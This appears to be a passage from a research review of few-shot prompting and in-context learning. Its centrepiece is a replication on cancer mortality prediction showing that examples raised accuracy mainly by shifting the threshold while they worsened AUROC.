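Real models may also gain less from each further example than the formula implies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits a modified version to Llama 3.1. Without a term for vectors added to the model's activations, it is

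$$\log\text{odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *b* is the starting log odds, *N* the number of examples and γ the strength of the evidence. If α were 0.5, four examples would count as two, and a gap due to wording would close more slowly than in the worked example. Predictions from the formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. However, the held-out cases differed from the others in the strength of the added vector, so this isn't a test on new wordings.

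A good fit is also weak evidence for the theory, because other curves fit about as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian curve with three others on small models trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues used. All four had nearly the same error when fitted to all the data. When they were fitted to only the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error, at 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best.

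Models can apply Bayes' rule much more accurately when they reason step by step. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models starting probabilities for invented protein classes, followed by experimental results, and asked for updated probabilities. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, recent models computed the simpler cases exactly, and when they could also run code, they came close on cases with no exact formula. The models were calculating deliberately from stated probabilities, so the results don't show that a model weighs the examples in a few-shot prompt the same way.

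Small transformers trained for these experiments give clearer results, but the results may not transfer to large language models. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer models to decide which of two sources had produced a set of numbers, with new sources each time. On one version of the task, the models scored 83%, against 84% for the best possible rule. On another, they scored 78% against 85%, and their outputs tracked the true likelihood ratio less closely when the numbers lay outside the training range. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance, because the labelled examples were the models' only information about the sources, whereas a large model classifying film reviews can also draw on its training.

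## A clinical replication that separates wording from examples

Researchers who add examples to a prompt often reword the instruction at the same time, so an improvement could come from either change. The interaction study by Qin and colleagues had this problem. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, separated the two changes on the medical task of predicting from a hospital discharge summary whether a cancer patient would die within 90 days.

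They were re-examining a method from *Leveraging Dynamic Prompting for Outcome Prediction of Cancer Patients* (Anil, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). For each new patient, the method finds the past patients with the most similar notes and puts their notes and outcomes in the prompt as examples. Anil and colleagues tested it on 503 patients with breast cancer and 475 with glioma, a brain tumour, and reported a 12% rise in accuracy for glioma. But their comparison changed the wording, the presence of labelled examples and the similarity of those examples all at once.

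### Five prompts

Zhan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one hospital in Boston. They assembled 14,164 records in 11 cancer cohorts, with 2,282 deaths within 90 days (16.1%). The death rate ranged from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. They kept 5,666 records for the final test and drew the examples from the rest.

The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It had to answer POSITIVE for survival or NEGATIVE for death. The risk score was the probability of NEGATIVE divided by the combined probability of both answers, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a prediction of death.

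The main prompts were:

- **Original wording, no examples.** This is the zero-shot prompt from the earlier study's code. It asks for the patient's "survival outlook" and a reply of POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, but doesn't define the two words.
- **Matched wording, no examples.** This is the last part of the few-shot prompt, minus the two phrases that mention examples. It defines both answers and lists things to consider, such as tumour progression and response to treatment.
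- **Random examples.** Five patients drawn at random, with their notes and outcomes, come before the patient in question.
- **Similar examples.** The five patients with the most similar notes take their place.
- **Similar examples, shuffled outcomes.** The same five patients appear, but with their outcomes exchanged among them.

The original wording is underspecified because it names the labels without defining them. The matched wording is a clear instruction, so the difference in performance between it and the prompts with examples is *I*ₖ − *I*₀, the gain over a clear instruction. Zhan and colleagues did not add examples to the original wording, so we can't tell how well examples would make up for its vagueness.

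### Ranking patients and labelling them

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient who died is paired with every survivor, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the patient who died has the higher score. A tie counts as half a pair:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{died}}>s_{\text{survived}})+\tfrac12 P(s_{\text{died}}=s_{\text{survived}})$$

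Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the measure doesn't depend on a cut-off, and one can rise while the other falls.

In a hypothetical group of ten patients, two die. Without examples, a model scores the two who die at 0.95 and 0.90, four of the survivors between 0.55 and 0.80, and the other four below 0.5. The ranking is perfect, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model predicts six deaths, so its accuracy is 60%.

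With examples, all the scores fall. The two patients who die now get 0.70 and 0.30, two survivors get 0.40, and the rest get less than 0.30. The model predicts one death and misses the other, for an accuracy of 90%. Yet it now ranks only 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, so the AUROC drops to 0.875. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 on the first set of scores would have given 100% accuracy without any examples.

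### What the wording and the examples each changed

The table gives averages over the 11 cancers. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and rates. With each cancer weighted equally, about 16 of every 100 patients died.

| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die | Deaths caught per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 68.8% | 16 |
| Matched wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 35.7% | 14 |
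| Random examples | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18.4% | 9 |
| Similar examples | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18.1% | 9 |
| Similar examples, shuffled outcomes | 0.825 | 83.2% | 18.3% | 9 |
| Matched wording, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 86.5% | 8.9% | 6 |
| Survival predicted for everyone | 0.5 | 83.6% | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy rose by 35.9 points between the original wording and the prompt with similar patients as examples, and 28.2 of those points came from the change of wording. Random patients brought the same further gain as similar ones. Someone who compared only the original wording with similar examples might wrongly credit the similar patients for the whole rise.

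The better wording also improved the ranking, raising AUROC by 0.025 on average. Compared with the matched wording without examples, similar examples lowered AUROC by 0.034 and random examples by 0.043. These pooled estimates differ slightly from the gaps in the table because they give more weight to cancers with more precise results. Random examples did worse than no examples in all 11 cancers. Similar examples did worse in ten and equally well in colorectal cancer.

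Similar examples beat random ones by only 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.018. Zhan and colleagues had decided to call two prompts equivalent if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero. They chose this margin after seeing preliminary results for three cancers, but the interval also lies within a stricter margin of 0.02.

Similar and random examples were equivalent only under the original method of finding similar patients. With a stronger text encoder, similar examples beat random ones by 0.021 but still ranked patients 0.019 worse than the matched wording alone, so they recovered about half of the loss from adding random examples.

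Shuffling the outcomes caused no detectable loss, which resembles Min and colleagues' finding that scrambled labels do little harm. But this version of the test is weaker, because for 48% of the patients all five neighbours had the same outcome, so shuffling left the prompt unchanged.

A larger model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Similar examples lowered its AUROC by 0.022 while raising its accuracy from 77.0% to 85.0%. Random examples lowered its AUROC by 0.013 and raised its accuracy to 83.1%. The results for the smaller model held after the researchers removed patients discharged to hospice, whose summaries nearly reveal the outcome.

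### A threshold in place of examples

If examples raise accuracy mainly by making the model predict death less often, a different cut-off should have the same effect. Zhan and colleagues chose one cut-off per cancer using the zero-shot scores of separate labelled patients, then applied it to the test patients. Accuracy rose to 86.5%, and in every cancer it was higher than with either kind of example. The comparison is reasonably fair, since both remedies need labelled patients.

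The best cut-offs were 0.998 or higher, so a patient with a score of 0.99 counted as a likely survivor. Nobody should read these scores as probabilities of death. A variant of batch calibration that needs no labels and sets the cut-off at the average score for each cancer didn't help, because it still predicted death for 36% of patients.

Accuracy is a poor target here because predicting survival for everyone scores 83.6%, higher than the average with examples, but identifies nobody at risk. Per 100 patients, adding similar examples to the matched wording removes about 13 false alarms but misses 5 more deaths. The fitted threshold misses another 3. A team deciding whom to see early might well prefer the matched wording with its original cut-off of 0.5, although it has the lowest accuracy of the three.

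Similar examples made the scores less extreme and lowered the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.144. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each patient's score and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival), so lower is better. But giving every patient the death rate for their cancer would achieve a lower Brier score, about 0.132.

### Why the ranking got worse

The search for similar patients did work. The proportion of deaths among a patient's five neighbours predicted the patient's own outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for random patients. The patient's own note was much more informative, since the model reached 0.86 from the note alone.

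To see how the examples entered the answer, Zhan and colleagues fitted a regression within each cancer:

$$z_{\text{few}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 z_{\text{zero}}+\beta_2 d+\varepsilon$$

Here *z* is the model's log odds of death, with and without examples, and *d* is the number of deaths among the five examples. All variables are measured in standard deviations. If examples had no influence, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be 0. With similar examples, the model's prediction from the note alone had a weight of 0.55 and the number of deaths had a weight of 0.43. The researchers conclude that the outcomes of similar examples partly displace the prediction from the note, which is the stronger signal.

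Part of the weight on *d* may be legitimate, because high-risk patients have neighbours who died more often. Random examples avoid this problem, but the number of deaths still had a weight of 0.17 when they were used. Showing more patients who died therefore pushes the answer towards death, regardless of the patient.

A study from Taiwan supports this with examples skewed the other way. In the cancer study, most of the example patients had survived, and predictions of death became rarer. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to predict deaths among 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, using only patients who had died as examples. Adding the examples lowered accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 from 64% to 50%, because the model predicted death for many more survivors. AUROC changed little, from 0.874 to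 0.861. With cut-offs chosen to balance the two kinds of error, accuracy was 75.9% without examples and 75.7% with them.

The format may have encouraged such copying. In the cancer study, each example ended with "For this example, the correct answer is" and the label. The researchers started the model's reply with "The correct answer is", so an induction head could have copied a label from any of the five examples.

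However, the number of deaths explains little of the damage from random examples. When the examples are random, that number is unrelated to the patient, so squaring the weights gives each factor's approximate share of the variation in the answers. The model's own reading accounts for about 60% and the number of deaths for 3%. More than a third of the variation comes from neither, so the text of the example notes or the length of the prompt probably caused most of the damage.

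Another control suggests that the text matters. In preliminary data, Zhan and colleagues chose random patients so that as many had died as among the similar patients. Prompts with these random examples ranked patients better than prompts with similar examples in all 11 cancers, by 0.019 on average, so the notes from similar patients did more harm. The researchers didn't repeat this control on the test patients.

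### What remained in the hidden state

The preliminary data also show where the loss occurs. Zhan and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's final hidden state, using 4,470 labelled records, and compared the probes' predictions with the model's own answers.

| AUROC | No examples | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.846 | 0.795 |
| Probe trained on the same kind of state | 0.860 | 0.845 |

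Adding examples lowered the answer's score by 0.051 but the probe's by only 0.015. Apparently, much of the information about risk remains in the hidden state, but the model uses it less well when producing an answer. The probe may be partly relying on information in the hidden state about the examples and their outcomes, which are themselves predictive, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents the patient's note as well as it did without examples.

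On the test patients, a probe trained on 8,126 labelled records beat the model's zero-shot answer by only 0.011. The notes were already so informative that five examples could hardly have added much.

### Was it the length of the prompt?

Five examples lengthened the average prompt from about 2,700 tokens to 16,000. When Zhan and colleagues replaced every note with a summary of up to 250 words, the prompt with examples shrank to about 2,500 tokens, and the loss from similar examples fell from 0.034 to 0.007. This is consistent with longer prompts hurting performance, but shorter examples also contain less text that could distract the model from the patient it is assessing.

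Studies disagree about whether a prompt's length alone hurts performance. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, hid irrelevant text from the model's attention but kept the distance it created between the evidence and the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the hiding itself is disruptive. When a small Qwen model had to find a four-digit code in a 32,000-token text, hiding numeric filler lowered its accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the text included other statements in the same format as the correct one, some of which gave a rival code.

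*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found that more than doubling the length of each item with irrelevant sentences hardly changed the success rate when the number of items stayed the same.

These results make the content of the example notes a more likely cause of the harm than their length, since a note about another cancer patient resembles the note the model has to judge. But looking up a code is much simpler than weighing a prognosis, and Liu found that padding with blank space badly hurt accuracy on exam questions. The cancer study did not test a prompt of equal length without examples. Padding the matched wording with neutral text would measure the effect of length, and padding it with other patients' notes, with the outcomes removed, would show how much harm the notes do without labels.

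### Where examples did improve the ranking

The study covers one hospital, one model family, one number of examples and one outcome. It also tests just two zero-shot wordings, so it can't show whether examples would make the model less sensitive to wording in general.

In the original study, examples improved the ranking in one of four comparisons. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, AUROC for glioma rose from 0.742 to 0.813. The other three, which involved breast cancer or a smaller model, showed no significant change. Since the best version also replaced full notes with summaries and used different wording, we don't know how much of the gain came from the examples.

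Zhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why examples may have helped more with glioma. About 39% of the glioma patients survived past the 14-month cut-off, so five neighbours would usually include both outcomes. The notes were also less decisive. The smaller Llama model was right 65.7% of the time from the full notes alone, and the majority outcome among the retrieved neighbours was right 65% of the time. When the two are about equally accurate, giving weight to the neighbours should do less harm and may help.

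Results with older models fit this account. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tables of hospital data and up to five examples of similar patients. AUROC rose in three of four cases. The only large gain was GPT-3.5's rise from 0.517, which is close to guessing, to 0.608. GPT-4 gained less than 0.01 on each task. The paper describes no control with random examples, so the gains may not have come from the patients' similarity.

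A broader test showed no clear advantage for examples. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven outcomes from intensive-care records. On one of their two databases, examples gave a higher AUROC than direct prompting in 18 cases, which is fewer than half if they compared every model on every outcome.

### Controls worth copying

Zhan and colleagues recommend four checks for studies that use similar patients as examples, and most of them would suit any few-shot experiment:

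1. Include random examples, with the same number and the same prompt, to find out whether similarity matters.
2. Give the zero-shot prompt the same wording as the few-shot prompt.
3. Report a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, together with accuracy, the share of positive predictions and the accuracy of always choosing the commonest class.
4. Compare the examples with a zero-shot prompt whose threshold comes from separate labelled data.

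The first three need no additional patients. The second takes the least work and, in this study, would have changed the reported accuracy gain the most. A study with long examples should also include a zero-shot prompt padded to the same length with visible, neutral text, as Liu recommends for any claim about the effect of length.

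## When examples do not help or do harm

In the cancer study, examples raised accuracy but made the model worse at ranking patients. Examples may also fit a task the user didn't intend, or convey too little of a complicated rule. The results may depend on which examples the user picked, and a model that can already do the task may gain nothing. A clearer instruction fixes some of these failures.

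### Examples that fit two rules

Suppose a prompt contains four short reviews with these labels:

| Review | Label | Positive? | About a film? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would gladly watch this film again. | 1 | yes | yes |
| The noodles were greasy and cold. | 0 | no | no |
| A funny film with a superb cast. | 1 | yes | yes |
| We waited an hour for a burnt pizza. | 0 | no | no |

The label 1 could mean that a review is positive or that it is about a film. Both rules predict all four labels, and they would predict the same labels for forty more reviews of the same kind, so adding those can't show which rule is meant. A labeled review that praises a restaurant would distinguish the rules. Without one, the answer depends on which rule the model was already more likely to follow.

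Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured this preference in two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 examples with the labels 0 and 1 and no instruction. The 1,200 test items were all cases on which the two rules disagree, such as praise for a restaurant. For a rule *h* and the model's answers *f*, the score is the share of the *N* items on which they match:

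$$\text{accuracy}_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=h(x_i)]$$

The scores for the two rules always add up to 100%. GPT-3 scored 92.4% for sentiment and 7.6% for topic. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic." almost completely corrected this failure, raising the topic score to 98.9%. Using "movie" and "food" as the labels instead raised it to 99.5%.

Other features were harder to impose. In several datasets, Si and colleagues paired the usual label with an alternative feature, such as text length, punctuation or the words two sentences share. The next table shows how often the models followed the alternative and how many percentage points each remedy added on average.

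| Remedy | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction naming the feature | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation after each example | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples fit only the intended rule | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The instruction did not help the base model, which fits Pecher and colleagues' poor results with instruction prompts on some base models. For the tuned model, it worked slightly better than replacing half of the examples. This is surprising because the replacement gave the model eight examples that contradicted the unintended rule. Even with those examples, it followed the intended rule only about 52% of the time.

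An instruction also has to name something the model can act on. On an entailment dataset, telling text-davinci-002 to sort texts by genre (government or fiction) raised the share of answers that did so from 28.7% to 70.7%. Telling it to sort by word overlap lowered the share that did so from 39.2% to 35.4%. These models date from 2020 and 2022. Newer ones probably follow such instructions much better, but a better model can't remove the ambiguity in the examples.

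### The choice and order of examples

Unlike a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt requires choosing which examples to use and what order to put them in. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed that order alone could make the difference between nearly state-of-the-art results and random guessing. This happened in models of every size they tested, and a good order for one model didn't carry over to another.

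More recent measurements are less dramatic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, put each of ten sets of examples in ten different orders. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy when only the order changed and when only the set changed. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Model | Same examples, new order | New examples, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
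| Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Average over all models and datasets | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that order matters about as much as selection, but their two figures overlap. If an order suits one set of examples but not another, the resulting variation is counted in both figures, which makes them more similar. The figures also can't simply be added. When both the examples and their order change, the average standard deviation should lie between 2.3 points, if all the variation due to order is counted in both figures, and 3.0 points, if none of it is.

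This raises the question of whether examples reduce the total variation or only move it from wording to selection. If the two sources act independently, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{examples}}$$

In a zero-shot prompt, only the wording contributes variation. In the SST2 test by Pecher and colleagues, adding examples cut the standard deviation due to wording from 4.04 points to 0.38 for instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1. By the same reasoning as before, Li and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 imply that the examples themselves add between 3.9 and 4.8 points of variation. If that applied to SST2, total variation would be about the same as without examples, or somewhat higher, although average accuracy would still be ten points higher.

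The true total on SST2 is probably lower, because a model that scores 95% has little room to vary. If the examples contribute 2 points, the total would be about half of the original 4.04. An experiment would need to vary wording, selection and order on the same questions to settle this. Li and colleagues didn't vary the wording, and Pecher and colleagues report deviations only for the wording.

Users can at least search for a good order for their examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on labelled data reached over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled items were enough to choose the order. But someone with 250 labelled items could also use them to choose the best wording for a zero-shot prompt. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

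The position of a single example can matter much more in some settings. *SMMILE* (2025) tested nine models on medical questions with images. In the worst case, performance was 47 percentage points lower when the first example had the same answer as the query than when such an example came later. This fits the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

### Random examples on top of a full set of definitions

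The variation among random sets also understates how much selection can matter. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models the codebook that human annotators use, which defines every category. They then added either random examples or those most similar to the query. The datasets were news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos, sorted into 49 policy categories.

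They measured F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of items given a label that really belong to it) and recall *R* (the share of items with that label that the model finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows F1 averaged over categories, with larger categories counting for more.

| Dataset and model | Codebook alone | With random examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral (7B) | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 |
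| Protests, Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 |
| Manifestos, Mistral (7B) | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 |
| Manifestos, Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 |
| Violence, Mistral (7B) | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 |
| Violence, Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 |

Adding random examples to a detailed instruction changed scores by −4 to +9 points (*I*ₖ − *I*₀). The largest losses were on the protest reports, where both models lost about 4 points. The only other loss was less than 1 point, for Mistral on the manifestos. A typical protest report has 444 words, compared with 17 and 27 for documents in the other two datasets. Long examples were also part of the problem in the cancer study, where replacing the notes with summaries removed most of the loss.

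Similar examples helped a great deal on two datasets, but most of that gain didn't require a language model. A simple vote among the labels of the same retrieved examples recovered 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement over the codebook alone. The model evidently got much of its benefit from the neighbours' labels, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well examples explain the categories. This benefit depends on having thousands of labelled texts to search, which someone writing four examples by hand won't have.

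### Rules that a few examples cannot convey

In *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 18 tasks with long specifications, most of them about extracting names, relations or events from text. They gave six models a short written instruction and, on most tasks, eight examples. GPT-4 did best overall but scored less than half the best published result on 10 of the 18 tasks. On event detection in ACE 2005, a dataset whose annotation guidelines run to 77 pages, GPT-4's F1 was 33.7%, against 73.5% for a model trained on the task.

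The results show that a short instruction with eight examples isn't enough, but they don't show whether the examples helped, because every prompt contained examples. The researchers also scored answers by matching strings, which may have lowered the scores.

Peng and colleagues attributed 29% of a sample of GPT-4's errors to misunderstanding the categories. For example, GPT-4 labelled 87% of one dataset's "transfer money" events as "transaction". A definition might correct such errors, but it is less likely to correct the 56% that came from overlooking details in the text. When the researchers added detailed descriptions of the categories, F1 rose from 31.2% to 36.9% on ACE event detection and fell slightly on the other four tasks they tried.

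Newer models make much better use of long guidelines. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) asked models to mark diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical abstracts. Giving GPT-5 the original human guidelines raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.73 on a dataset with several subtle types of disease mention, but by only 0.05 and 0.02 on two other datasets. Guidelines seem to help most when a dataset's conventions are hardest to guess.

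Reasoning also helped. With the same guidelines on the disease dataset, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.55 and its ordinary chat model 0.29. Kim and colleagues then had each reasoning model study its errors on ten labelled documents and write extra rules, which raised scores by another 0.01 to 0.03. This method uses labelled examples to improve the instructions instead of showing them in the prompt. The study had no few-shot condition, so we can't tell whether showing them would have worked better.

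Some evidence suggests that examples do help. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI tools that had been given a guide for rating how demanding school mathematics tasks are. Adding eight examples raised one tool's score from 7 to 8 out of 12, and the other's from 6 to 9. But without examples, the first tool had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on six of the 12 tasks between two versions. Twelve tasks are too few to distinguish a real gain from such instability.

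Even a complete specification doesn't guarantee success. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on new rules or facts supplied in the prompt, such as a product manual or an unfamiliar regulation. In the original evaluation, the best model fully solved fewer than 24% of them, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026). Yet 95.5% of the requirements could be traced to the supplied text, as explicit statements, validation patterns or worked examples, so the failures came mostly from not finding or applying them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* proposes that the model first list the requirements itself and then check its answer against the list.

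Examples can also work against an instruction. Mishra and colleagues simulated a policy change by swapping the definitions of two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", but left the old labels on the similar examples. The next table shows F1 on the protest reports, scored against the new definitions.

| Prompt | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| New definitions, no examples | 0.349 | 0.470 |
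| New definitions, examples with old labels | 0.221 | 0.279 |
| New definitions, examples with new labels | 0.567 | 0.597 |

Outdated examples were worse than none for both models. On the other two datasets they sometimes helped, probably because the swap affected fewer documents and the examples were still correct for the rest. A clearer instruction is unlikely to solve this, since the codebook already contained the new definitions. An office that changes what counts as urgent should therefore relabel its examples when it updates its written rule.

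### Models that already know how to do the task

Examples for mathematics problems often include a full solution, known as a chain of thought, to show the model how to reason. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples still help recent models, including Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. In every prompt, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

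The apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from making replies easier to score. The usual scoring software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but zero-shot replies didn't always end with their boxed answer. The examples showed a reply ending in "So the answer is" and a number, which the software could read. Changing the software or the requested format could have the same effect.

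Once Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer for every prompt, eight examples generally did no better than none on the stronger models, whichever of seven methods was used to select them. In a test that varied the number of examples, few-shot prompts occasionally beat zero-shot by around 0.2 percentage points, but on MATH nearly all of them did worse. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models mostly ignored the examples.

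Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did gain significantly from examples. Examples written by stronger models also worked better than ordinary ones, and six of them raised the largest Qwen2.5 model above its zero-shot score on MATH. So a strong model can still benefit from examples, but ordinary solutions add little to what it can already do.

Reasoning models may do worse with examples. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test that changes the rules of everyday situations, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved every problem without examples but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. Other models could lose more, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

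*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for smaller models in the R1 family. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, one worked example raised accuracy relative to a direct prompt by 303% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 467% for the one with 32 billion. A score that rises by 467% can't have started above 18%, so the direct prompt worked very badly for the larger model. The prompt with the example also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding a second or third example often lowered accuracy again.

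OpenAI's advice to developers agrees with most of this evidence. According to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, reasoning models benefit less from few-shot prompts than other models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's advice to try a reasoning model without examples first and add some only if needed. A general OpenAI help page recommends the same order for the company's models, with fine-tuning as the last step. *Prompt engineering*, a newer OpenAI guide that suggests GPT-5.5 as a default, adds that reasoning models and GPT models may need different prompts.

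This is practical advice that no published measurements support. It makes most sense for tasks like mathematics, where the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Even a stronger model can't infer a private label or an unusual format, so the prompt has to specify it with an instruction or an example.

### Uneven results as the number of examples grows

An average over models can hide losses in some of them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, asked six models to sort 300 patient messages into four groups: self-care, a routine visit, urgent review or emergency care. All prompts contained the same triage instructions. The scores are macro-F1, which weights every group equally.

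| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
| Average | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

Four of the six models did worse with four examples than with none, yet all six did better with twelve. Someone who tested Llama with only four examples would have concluded that examples do harm and missed a 9-point gain.

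The losses with four examples are 1 to 3 points, about the size of the variation Li and colleagues found between random sets and orders. Zhou and Li used one set of each size, so four different examples might have given a different result. Most of the gains with twelve examples are larger, but the test set is small and the confidence intervals extend about 5 points on either side.

The examples were also deliberately chosen as clear cases, which can't show a model where the borderline lies. Urgent review remained the hardest group, with an F1 of at most 0.341 in the best configurations. When two models agreed on that label, they were right only about a quarter of the time. More precise definitions might help a little, but the annotators had already revised their guidelines six times. Many messages also leave out how severe the symptoms are or how they have changed, and neither instructions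 nor examples can supply those details.

Using many more examples doesn't remove the unevenness. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100, 200 or 300 examples on six tasks, with 200 test questions each. Their zero-shot prompts already stated the task and restricted the form of the answer.

| Task | No examples | 100 | 200 | 300 |
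|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5% | 62.5% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Following directions | 66.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about a passage | 90.0% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Social situations | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Checking facts | 80.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| Average | 74.5% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 76.9% |

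At best, 200 examples produced 40 more right answers out of 1,200. Krazius and colleagues tested only whether the best configuration on each task differed significantly from the second best. They found no significant difference, but this doesn't show whether examples beat the zero-shot prompt. They also used separate sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples, so the content changed along with the number, and the columns don't isolate the effect of quantity.

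Accuracy fell slightly on the questions about a passage, where the query already contains the text needed for the answer. On average, a few relevant examples did as well as hundreds of fixed ones. When Krazius and colleagues retrieved the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300, average accuracy was 78.3%, half a point above the best result with a fixed set, and the prompt was much shorter. On following directions, however, retrieved examples reached at most 68.0%, compared with 71.5% for 300 fixed ones.
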